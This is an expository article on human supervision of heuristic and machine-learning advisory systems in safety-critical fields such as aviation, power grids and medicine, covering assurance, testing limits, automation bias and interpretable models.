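# Human supervision of heuristic algorithms that advise on safety-critical decisions

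## Heuristic methods, advisory systems and safety-critical decisions

A heuristic method is a procedure that often gives good answers but has no proof of when it will fail. Engineers have long wanted to use such methods for safety-critical decisions, which can kill or seriously injure someone if they are wrong. A common compromise is an advisory system, a program that sends its recommendations to a person instead of directly to equipment. This person, called the supervisor, decides whether to accept, change or reject the advice.

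### An adviser for engine faults

*Flight Deck Engine Advisor* (Shontz, Records and Antonelli, 1992) describes a prototype that Boeing developed for NASA to help airline pilots deal with jet engine malfunctions. Cockpit alarms at the time went off only after something had gone wrong, which left the crew little time to respond. The crew also could not tell from the alarm alone what to do. Many different faults can cause a flameout, where combustion in the engine stops, and the right response depends on the fault and the circumstances. Certain engines, for example, used to flame out in heavy rain. The crew could restart the engine if they reacted at once and did not move the throttles. Otherwise, they had to leave it off for the rest of the flight.

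The prototype grew out of Faultfinder, a NASA research system whose parts Kathy Abbott describes in *Fault Diagnosis*. A monitor compares sensor readings such as rotor speed, exhaust temperature and fuel flow with the values that a model of a healthy engine gives for the same conditions, and turns the differences into symptoms such as "higher than expected". A diagnostic stage then uses if-then rules to match symptoms to faults. Another stage uses a model of how the components affect one another. Finally, the system displays corrective actions to the pilot.

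One of the faults was a hung start, in which an engine lights but never reaches idling speed. In the case Boeing's propulsion experts described, a fuel valve had stuck. One rotor reached only 67 per cent of idling speed, and the exhaust temperature later rose to 13 per cent above normal. The team wrote rules for this pattern and ran them on the monitor's output for a hung start on the ground, where they fired correctly. But the monitor had produced only one such file, so the trial gives little indication of how the rules would perform on other hung starts. In the monitor's reports on healthy engines, about 10 per cent of the entries contained symptoms, compared with about 6 per cent for an engine with light ice damage. The team greatly reduced the false symptoms but could not eliminate them.

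As a hypothetical example, suppose an aid of this kind gave 1,000 diagnoses in service, 20 of them wrong. If the pilots corrected 15 of the 20, their catch rate (the share of wrong advice that the supervisor corrects) would be 75 per cent. If they also replaced 10 of the 980 correct diagnoses with wrong decisions, their wrongful override rate (the share of correct advice that the supervisor replaces with a wrong decision) would be about 1 per cent. Both rates depend partly on failure diversity, the degree to which person and machine fail on different cases. A pilot who relies on the same broken temperature sensor as the program will tend to be wrong when the program is.

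### What makes a method heuristic

A method is heuristic if no one can tell beforehand where it will go wrong, however often it is right. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) is an attempt to prove limits on how often a language model, a program trained on text to produce likely continuations, will give an undesired reply. Training meant to align a model with human intentions makes such replies rare but does not eliminate them. Even a sound limit on their frequency would not identify which replies will be undesired.

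Three kinds of heuristic method matter here. One is the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules, like the engine adviser's, in a specialised field. Its developers interview people who are good at a task, write down their rules of thumb and add a mechanism that applies them. John Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a study for NASA, calls these rules of thumb surface knowledge. He calls a model of how the thing works deep knowledge. Such a model usually exists for machines, because somebody designed them. A program that has one still needs heuristics to pick out which model and which information matter in a given situation.

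Approximate search is another kind. Rushby gives the example of finding the fault in an electrical circuit. A complete method would go through every combination of broken components, calculate the symptoms each would cause, and stop when they match the symptoms observed. But with thirty components that either work or do not, there are 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, about a billion. A heuristic search tries the promising ones first and may never reach the rest. Different paths may lead to different answers, and the path the program takes can depend on a detail of how someone typed the input.

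A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Nobody writes rules for it; instead, a training procedure changes these numbers until the outputs for a set of examples come close to the desired ones. Language models are neural networks. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that conventional networks provide no principled measure of the uncertainty in their outputs, and that their performance can drop without warning when the inputs in use differ from those in training. They cite an image recognition experiment in which changing a single, carefully chosen pixel caused a network to misclassify 73.8 per cent of the images attacked, with an average confidence of 98.7 per cent in the wrong classifications.

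An analysable system, by contrast, is simple enough for engineers to establish its behaviour for all relevant inputs by proof, exhaustive testing or inspection. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1985) explains how older branches of engineering made systems analysable. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of an analogue device, so a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. A switching device with few states lacks this continuity, but engineers can test every state. Ordinary software has a vast number of states and no continuity, so it is hard to analyse even without heuristics.

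A system is humanly controllable if it is simple and slow enough for a trained person to predict what it will do and intervene in time. A circuit that trips within a millisecond may be fully analysable, but it is not humanly controllable because no person could intervene before it acts.

### Parnas's two kinds of artificial intelligence

Parnas wrote his essays when he resigned from a panel that advised the United States government on computing for missile defence. Some people hoped that artificial intelligence would supply the software, but he replied that the term covered two different things.

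He defined AI-1 as the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. The set of such problems changes over time, and arithmetic would have qualified in the Middle Ages. He defined AI-2 as a set of techniques, called heuristic or rule-based programming, in which the programmer asks experts for their rules of thumb and encodes the answers. Speech recognition based on probability theory is only AI-1, while a program that uses rules of thumb for a task with a known exact algorithm is only AI-2.

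Parnas had seen outstanding work on AI-1 problems, most of it by ordinary scientific methods, but he objected to the way AI-2 programs are developed. The programmer starts with the rules that people give for their own behaviour, which turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. The programmer then adds a rule each time a case turns up that the existing ones do not cover, but nobody works out what the rules do as a whole. Parnas wrote that the usual result is a program whose behaviour is "poorly understood and hard to predict", and he concluded that nobody should trust such systems. The Boeing team also built up its diagnostic rules one fault at a time, as data on each became available.

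A neural network shares the feature of AI-2 that Parnas objected to, although it does not fit his definition because no expert dictates its rules. Its developers adjust it until it does well on the cases they have, and they can only expect that it will behave a certain way on others.

### Why heuristic software is hard to assure

Assurance means producing evidence that a system is fit for its use. Rushby adopted Parnas's two senses and argued that each raises its own problems. NASA was interested in "intelligent cockpit aids", and Rushby named the agency's prototype fault monitor as an example of what might be used in flight first.

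One difficulty on the problem side is the lack of precise requirements. Software fails when it doesn't do what its users require, so without written requirements, failure has no clear meaning and testers have nothing to test against. Developers of expert systems often left requirements out, sometimes because the task was vague and sometimes because the system's abilities emerged only as they tinkered with it. Rushby quotes Green and Keyes on the resulting vicious circle, in which customers did not ask for verification because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because customers did not ask.

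Heuristic techniques can be unstable, in that very similar inputs may give "wildly different outputs". This makes it risky to assume that a system will handle untested cases correctly because it handled similar ones correctly in testing. Loading a beam with ten tonnes gives an engineer good evidence of how it will behave under nine, but an expert system's correct diagnosis of one set of symptoms is much weaker evidence that it will correctly diagnose a set that differs in one reading.

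Failures may also go unnoticed, because the system's users do not independently know the right answer. Almost any diagnosis can look reasonable when the system gives it. The error is discovered later, if at all, when a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic takes the engine apart. This is a problem for an advisory system, because the supervisor is supposed to notice errors when the decision is made.

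Rushby worried about experts who cannot describe their own thinking and about shortcuts in the logic of the programs that applied the rules. Neither complaint has much to do with a trained network. The three main reasons still apply, though not all equally.

Requirements are, if anything, a harder problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) deals with safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A conventional safety case relies on validating the system against fixed requirements, and it holds until the design changes. A company that builds on another firm's language model cannot count on that, because the supplier may update the model at any time. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), on language models in cars, adds that those who deploy a model have very little control over how its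 makers trained and tested it.

Instability also persists in language models. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how small, sometimes accidental changes to the input can cause large, arbitrary shifts in output. Language models can also give different results for the same input. To measure this, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, several times on each task in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their score for a task is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. They also reworded instructions without changing the meaning, and compared the agents' stated confidence with their results.

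Across fifteen models and two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Consistency needed the most work, along with predictability, meaning whether a system's confidence shows when it is likely to fail. These systems were agents that act rather than advise, and the result covers only one set of models in a fast-moving field. Still, a supervisor deciding which advice to check has to rely on consistency and predictability.

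Whether failures go unnoticed depends more on the task. A user can run code and see it crash, but cannot check a diagnosis or a forecast so quickly. In such tasks, language models' errors may be harder to notice than those of expert systems, because they tend to look like good answers. *Assured autonomy* (2025) explains that a language model produces the most plausible continuation of a text, whereas correctness in safety-critical work means meeting definite conditions.

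### Advising, acting with a veto and acting alone

A program that has diagnosed a failing engine could display "shut down engine 2" and wait for the pilot to do it, announce that it will shut the engine down in ten seconds unless the pilot cancels, or shut the engine down itself. It is an advisory system only in the first case. In the second, it acts subject to a human veto, so the pilot's inaction counts as consent. In the third, it acts alone. Autonomy comes in degrees, as Alves and colleagues remark of vehicles, and engineers have drawn up scales with many more than three levels.

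Rushby calls expert systems that advise an operator "decision aids" and those that control another system directly "autonomous". He also reports folklore that people seldom use decision aids merely as aids, because they either follow them completely or ignore them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other available evidence. Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided skill through regular use of an aid.

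Software can also check other software through a runtime monitor, a simple, separately verified component that examines each output during operation and blocks or replaces any outside set limits. The limits may come from what Rushby calls a minimum competency requirement, a precise statement of the worst acceptable performance for a system.

People who have considered whether heuristic algorithms should have a part in safety-critical decisions take five positions:

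- The algorithm may advise, provided that a competent person makes the decision.
- Engineers should simplify the system until they can analyse it or a trained person can control it.
- The algorithm may stay as complex as it is if checkable limits enclose it and stop any output that falls outside them.
- Nobody should count human supervision as a safeguard until tests have shown that it works for the task in question.
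- Measured performance should settle who has the last word, whether that turns out to be the person, the machine or some combination of them.

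## The case for letting the algorithm advise and a person decide

Supporters of letting a heuristic algorithm advise on safety-critical decisions accept that nobody can predict when it will be wrong, but they argue that an adviser does not have to be that predictable. To certify an algorithm to act alone, engineers must show that it behaves acceptably on every input it could receive. A person who receives its advice only has to judge one recommendation in one situation, which is often much easier.

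When a power line carries too much current, control-room engineers can change how the lines connect, move generation from one power station to another, limit consumption or use batteries. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that the range of possible actions grows with the size of the network. Engineers now draw on experience to think of an option, then run a simulation to see whether it would work. A heuristic program could search through far more options, and the engineers could test its suggestions in the same simulator. They would not need proof that the search always finds a good answer, provided that someone checks the answer it has found.

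### What the person contributes

The person may have evidence that the algorithm lacks. For instance, a railway dispatcher might learn by phone that a passenger has fallen ill on a train, while the rescheduling program has only the train's location. Mussi and colleagues describe a rail design in which operators check the program's plans against such outside information.

A person may also recognise a situation the designers did not foresee. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, warn that a medical aid can give bad advice even when it works as its developers intended. The patient may have an unusual combination of conditions, or the hospital may lack something the treatment requires. A doctor might notice either problem. In *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fox called people "the most versatile and creative problem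 solvers on the planet", despite the well-known limits of human thinking.

After an accident, investigators can ask a controller what she saw, what else she considered and why she chose as she did. Her account may be unreliable, since experts often describe their own reasoning badly, but investigators can challenge it and compare it with her colleagues' accounts. She can also be held accountable for the decision. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an analysis of the law on flawed clinical aids, explains that clinicians must exercise their own judgement whether or not they have such an aid.

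Wrong advice from an algorithm has no effect until someone acts on it, and a new reading or a colleague's objection may stop the error before then. But delay can also do harm, and the pilots in the last section whose engine flamed out in heavy rain had to react at once. This part of the argument is therefore strongest for decisions that can wait a few minutes.

Finally, having a person decide lets society use methods that could not be certified to act alone. A document from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, mentions helping an operator recover from a fault as a possible use of AI in nuclear plants. It also notes that current AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave, and that their opacity makes hazard analysis very difficult. A regulator would therefore have little basis for letting such a program control a reactor, but the program could still suggest causes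 of a fault to an operator, who would check them against the instruments. Operators working without this help also make mistakes.

### Seven conditions

The argument fails if the person has no real chance to stop an error. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four requirements for an effective supervisor from work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Whether supervisors have these depends largely on the arrangements around them. Confining an algorithm to advice takes seven:

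- The algorithm's output reaches the equipment only through the person.
- The person has evidence that does not come from the algorithm.
- There is enough time to check the advice and to do something else instead.
- The person can refuse the advice without penalty.
- There is a safe procedure for when advice is absent.
- Someone records the advice, the decision and the outcome.
- The organisation has decided in advance when it will withdraw the tool.

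Mussi and colleagues describe a prototype assistant for grid controllers. Its screen shows one alert that the line between nodes 5 and 10 is overloaded and another that a single further outage could cause trouble elsewhere. It recommends changing the connections at substation 5 or reducing the output of generator 2 by 3 megawatts. Suppose the advice about the substation is wrong because the grid's data show a breaker there as closed when it is actually open, and the change would overload a second line.

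If the assistant could operate the breakers itself, the harm would be done before the controller had read the recommendation. Indirect paths are easier to overlook. For example, another program might take the assistant's output and adjust the generators automatically. Some of the designs in Mussi and colleagues' air-traffic case would not meet this condition. The system plans how to divide airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers. At low levels of automation, a supervisor evaluates its recommendations, but at the highest level, the system carries out its plan and people can only revise it afterwards.

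The controller also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the algorithm's data. She can simulate the change at substation 5, but if the simulator uses the same breaker data, the bad advice will look safe. A call to a maintenance crew at the substation would reveal the problem. Without a separate source like this, she won't catch errors in the data she shares with the algorithm, just as the broken temperature sensor misleads both the pilot and the engine adviser.

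The clinician's assessment can also influence the program's, and the program's agreement then gives the clinician false reassurance. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a language model. Clinician and program were each meant to assess the case independently, and the program then compared the two assessments. In some cases the program went first, and in others the clinician typed in an assessment before seeing the program's. In a later analysis of 58 cases, half of each kind, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the program's list in 48 per cent of the cases where the clinician had gone first, compared with 3 per cent where the program had.

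How much time is enough depends on what the person would do after rejecting the advice. Grid engineers use the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose the overloaded line will disconnect automatically at 14:20. Changing the substation, as the algorithm advises, takes two minutes, so the controller must decide on it by 14:18. Reducing the generator's output takes eight minutes, so she must decide on that by 14:12. If the advice arrives at 14:05 and she needs six minutes to check it, she finishes at 14:11 and can still reduce the generator's output. If it arrives at 14:10, she finishes at 14:16, which is too late for the generator. Even if she has found the advice to be wrong, she can only follow it or let the line disconnect.

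A large volume of advice uses up time in the same way. Faas and colleagues gave each participant in their workshops 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. Mistakes in marking are rarely dangerous, but a controller who receives hundreds of recommendations per shift would face the same choice.

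A penalty for refusing advice means the controller needs stronger doubts before she will refuse it. Suppose that following wrong advice would cause 100 units of harm and that reducing the generator unnecessarily would cause 1. If she thinks the advice has a probability *q* of being wrong, she should refuse it when 100*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above about 1 per cent. Now suppose that her employer reprimands her for unnecessary refusals, and that she counts a reprimand as 24 units of harm. She would then refuse only when 100*q* is greater than 25(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 20 per cent, so she would follow advice that she thinks has a one in ten chance of being wrong. An employer could create such a penalty unintentionally, for example by asking controllers for written reasons only when they refuse advice.

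The controller must also be able to keep the grid safe when the assistant fails. Mussi and colleagues call for clear notification of failures and the ability to return to manual control. Notification matters because an empty list of recommendations could mean that the grid needs no action or that the program has crashed. If it crashed at 14:00 and nobody noticed, the controller might wait for advice until it was too late to reduce the generator's output. A safe procedure could require her to reduce it early, at some cost, if no advice had arrived by a fixed time. She would also need regular practice at handling overloads unaided to keep her skills.

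Fox and Thomson suggest keeping records in something like an aircraft's black box, with one log of the medical information and decisions and another of the program's internal operations, with times. A grid version would record the recommendation, the breaker data behind it, the controller's decision and reasons, and what happened to the line. Without such a log, each piece of wrong advice looks like an isolated incident, the same faulty data can mislead the next shift, and nobody can work out a catch rate. Refused advice is harder to assess because nobody sees what would have happened if it had been followed. Grid engineers can replay it in a simulator with the correct breaker position, but doctors usually have no equivalent.

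Without an agreed rule for withdrawal, a tool with known faults tends to stay in use until it does harm. Suppose the log records three dangerous recommendations in a month, all of which controllers caught. Managers might conclude that supervision works and keep the tool, and a fourth might then reach a tired controller at the end of a night shift. The rule could set a maximum number of dangerous recommendations, including those that controllers caught. It should also require a fresh assessment when the program changes. Mussi and colleagues envisage a grid assistant that learns continuously from operators' feedback, and last year's record may be a poor guide to how such a program behaves now.

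### From expert systems to recent designs

Fox made much of the early case for this arrangement in medicine. He and Subrata Das wrote *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book on AI in hazardous applications. According to Fox (2001), in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, the book combines techniques from expert systems and software engineering with methods from logic programming and AI planning. In an interview with MIRI, he worried that an aid might contain programming errors, recommend inappropriate treatment or deskill the professionals who have final responsibility for patients. He therefore thought that AI developers, like drug companies, had a duty of care even though doctors had the final say, and that they would probably need regulation to make them fulfil it.

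Fox and Thomson proposed matching the precautions to the risk. Developers would begin with a limited hazard analysis and assign the decision aid to one of four levels. The highest is for aids whose advice could itself cause significant, avoidable harm, for example by recommending a drug that is dangerous for the patient, and the lowest is for those with no identifiable effect on illness or death. Many suppliers relied on disclaimers instead, but these offered limited protection, according to the legal opinion available to Fox and Thomson. Fox and Thomson also suggested "guardian" functions, which would monitor how people used the aid and intervene if a decision looked wrong or nobody had dealt with a hazard. A warning would fit the advisory role, but a program that could block a prescription would have some control over the treatment.

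Boeing's engine adviser followed the same principle in the cockpit by leaving the pilots in charge of the engines. But leaving people in charge achieves little if, as folklore held, they simply obey such aids or ignore them.

Several recent designs try to prevent this by giving the person a more active part. Mussi and colleagues note that people who only monitor a system soon lose vigilance and become tired. They propose making the operator a "director" who instructs AI agents that divide up the work. They also suggest separating goals from the steps for reaching them. For example, a program might recommend cutting the load in one region by 20 per cent, and show which local generators it would start and how it would reroute power. An operator could then agree with the goal but object to one of the steps. These are proposals, and the researchers acknowledge there is little evidence on how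 greater transparency affects operators' performance.

Everett and colleagues tested their design in a trial using written cases. Clinicians scored 75 per cent on average with conventional resources, 85 per cent when the program gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it gave its opinion second. An earlier study with the same cases had found no significant benefit from an unmodified language model, so the researchers attribute the improvement to how they organised the collaboration. But comparing separate studies is less reliable than comparing groups within one, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from meeting a patient. The program alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who used it. The trial is good evidence that the advice helped the clinicians, but it does not show that they improved on the program.

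### The assumption that people can recognise bad advice

The argument assumes that the person can tell good advice from bad. If he or she cannot, the person may follow bad advice even when all seven conditions hold. The argument's supporters recognise this. Mussi and colleagues write that it remains an open question how far human oversight is feasible, and they describe how a grid operator who trusted an assistant too much could fail to intervene manually and allow widespread outages. Coiera, Westbrook and Wyatt (2006), in *The Safety and Quality of Decision Support Systems*, argue that testing the software alone cannot establish whether an aid is effective, because the result also depends on its users, who may be busy or short of resources.

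In Everett and colleagues' trial, the clinicians who answered before seeing the program's answers could then revise their own. Revision raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

If a controller could not tell good advice from bad at all, her refusals would be no better than chance. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and she refused one in ten at random. On average, she would stop two of the wrong ones and let 18 through, while refusing 98 that were correct.

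The assumption is more reasonable for some tasks than for others. Preventing train collisions hardly depends on it, because signals work independently of the rescheduling system and protect trains even if the dispatcher accepts a bad plan. A grid controller with a simulator and reliable data can test most recommendations before acting on them. A doctor often has no such test for a diagnosis, and must judge the program's opinion largely by comparing it with her own.

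## The case for simplifying until the system can be analysed or controlled

Some engineers and computer scientists would replace a diagnostic program with a simpler one rather than ask a doctor to judge a diagnosis she has no way to test. The new program would be simple enough for its developers to find its errors before anyone uses it. If that were not possible, these engineers and scientists would simplify and slow down the whole process until a trained person could catch errors as they happen. If they could do neither, they would not use the program.

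### Analysis and control are separate demands

People can easily confuse analysable systems with humanly controllable ones, because very simple devices are both. For example, an engineer can work out everything a kettle's thermostat will do, and anyone can switch the kettle off.

The circuit that trips within a millisecond is analysable but acts too fast for a person to control. Conversely, a person could control a neural network that set the outlet gate of a reservoir, even if nobody could establish what it would do for every combination of rainfall, inflow and forecast. The motor might move the gate only a few centimetres a minute, and the river downstream might take hours to rise. An attendant who saw the gate opening too far could then estimate how high the river would be by evening, stop the motor and close the gate by hand.

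*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work to set out what control requires. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A human controller should also have a model of how the algorithm behaves. The attendant has little idea how the network behaves, but the river is slow enough for her to correct the network's errors. She would not have time if the network controlled a chemical reactor that could overheat in seconds.

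Engineers can use analysis to remove faults from a design before it enters service, but only faults that arise in situations they thought to describe. If a tree trunk jams the gate, a proof that the program sends the right commands is of no use, but an attendant with a winch may be able to clear it. Dobbe repeats Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A program can do what its specification requires and still contribute to an accident if the specification is wrong for the circumstances.

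### Parnas and Hoare on software that nobody understands

Computer hardware and software both have a vast number of states, but manufacturers build hardware from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind exhaustively. Programs rarely have this repetitive structure. Programmers can divide them into modules small enough to analyse, but Parnas warned that surprises still arise from how the modules interact.

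The missile-defence software would have met neither demand, because nobody could have tested it under realistic conditions and a war would have left people almost no time to intervene.

Parnas also doubted that heuristic techniques worked well enough to justify the loss of understanding. He found that the programs he examined closely handled a few obvious cases but failed in general. The usual success story at the time was an expert system that configured VAX computers. Parnas had read that it had become "a maintenance nightmare", and he believed that a conventional program could do the job better, since engineers had designed the computers from well-understood parts. On this view, a developer who studies the problem properly can often find a method that is both more reliable and easier to understand. His evidence was mostly personal experience, and not all of it has held up. Speech recognition,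 his example of a problem that sound mathematics can solve, now relies largely on neural networks that nobody can analyse in his sense.

In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) described two ways to design software. One is to make it "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies", and the other is to make it so complicated that there are no obvious ones. He considered the first far more difficult, partly because designers have to accept limited objectives. A reviewer who finds no faults in a design of the second kind has learned little about whether it has any.

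Hoare had learned this from a failure. In the 1960s he was responsible for a large software project at the British computer manufacturer Elliott Brothers, which abandoned it after more than thirty person-years of programming. A senior manager told him he had let his programmers do things he did not understand. Hoare thought this was absurd, because no one person could understand the whole of a modern software product, but he later decided the manager was right. From then on he allowed nothing he did not understand and accepted no request that would take more than three months. The programmers began to deliver on time. He had also divided them into small teams that each worked closely with one group of customers, which may also have helped.

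Hoare was talking about compilers and operating systems, where programmers wrote every line. A neural network is further from his ideal because few of its parameters have a meaning that a reviewer could check.

### Perrow on accidents that operators cannot follow

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar view by studying accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear when one part affects another in an expected and visible order, as on an assembly line. They are complex when parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot immediately see or understand. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to pause and think.

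Perrow considered universities complex but loosely coupled, and loose coupling gives people time to correct mistakes. Dams are tightly coupled, but their interactions are fairly linear. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. He argued that such systems will eventually have accidents in which several small failures combine, however conscientious their staff.

His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. A reading from another instrument led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. In Dobbe's terms, they could not observe the state of the process, and their model of the reactor no longer matched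 its actual state.

Perrow warned that safety devices can add complexity. A heuristic adviser could do so too. At Three Mile Island, an adviser that received the same misleading signal as the operators might have confirmed their mistake. Perrow proposed making systems less complex or less tightly coupled, and abandoning those, including nuclear power, for which neither would be enough. Simpler interactions help both operators and engineers, while looser coupling mainly helps operators.

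Perrow's theory is hard to test because he placed systems on its two scales by judgement, and because a very long period without an accident does not disprove a prediction that one will happen eventually.

### Why testing cannot replace analysis

A developer might reply that nobody needs to understand a complicated program if it passes enough tests. The tester can calculate how many tests are enough. If a program fails on each demand with probability *p*, its chance of handling *n* independent demands without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

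| Failure rate to rule out | Demands needed with no failure | Time at 100 demands a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 82 years |

For a rate of one in 10,000, a single failure would raise the total number of demands the tester needs from 30,000 to about 47,000.

Critical systems on airliners must meet much stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce the first failure.

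Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability for that observer that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer can be 99 per cent confident only that it will last about another ten hours.

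An observer who wants more confidence than this must have had good reason to trust the program before the test began. The developers' record gives only weak reason. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* projects so far, and the observer again started with no opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next will fail is one in twelve. Analysis can give a better reason, but only if the design is simple enough to analyse.

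Correcting each fault as it appears helps less and less as testing goes on. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time then expected before the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule this out only with another long run without failures.

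#### Testing an adviser

An advisory system can take less time to test than a flight-control computer, since it usually receives fewer inputs and need not meet such a strict requirement. Butler and Finelli calculate the effect of the number of inputs, keeping the one-in-a-billion requirement and assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.32 years. They add that somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. A hospital that wanted 30,000 tests of a diagnostic aid would need 30,000 patients whose true diagnosis it had established by other means.

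In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short article looking back on their work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. But the simulation could be wrong, and so could the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is right. If the oracle wrongly accepts one answer in 1,000, a million tests without an apparent failure cannot establish a failure rate of one in a million.

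The tests must also resemble the situations in which people will use the program. The 1993 paper points out that nobody can calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Testing is still useful despite these limits. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit, because the reliability testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. In 1993 they cited British guidance that nuclear engineers should never assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that failure rate takes about 30,000 successful tests, which is practical for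 some systems. Plants that need a lower risk must then get it from separate safety mechanisms.

### A readable model of pneumonia risk

Testing can also miss an error that is built into the test data. In the 1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, it had a 0.86 probability of assigning the higher risk to the one who died. The probability was 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each factor.

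But a program that learned explicit rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern existed in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A program that used this pattern to send such patients home would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers thought the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients despite its lower score.

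Rich Caruana and colleagues told this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published in 2015, and returned to the problem with a newer kind of model. It calculates the log-odds of death, a rescaled probability, as

*b* + Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *b* is a constant and each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age or blood pressure. Each *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is a curve that shows how one fact changes the risk, and each *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> is a coloured chart for a pair of facts. A doctor can look at every curve and chart, which together with *b* make up the whole model.

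The model again learned that asthma lowers the risk, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers could see these terms and proposed that experts remove or redraw them. The model scored about 0.86 on the pneumonia data, slightly better than the 0.85 of random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

Tests on further patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma rule. The patients with asthma among them had received the same intensive care, so the rule would have improved the model's score. Someone had to read the rule and know that asthma is dangerous for a person with pneumonia. A false pattern in a less familiar factor might have been mistaken for a discovery.

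### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin generalised from such cases to argue for models that people can read directly. Many developers instead keep an opaque model and add a tool that explains its outputs, usually by fitting a simpler model to them. Rudin objects that the explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because the original would then be unnecessary. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

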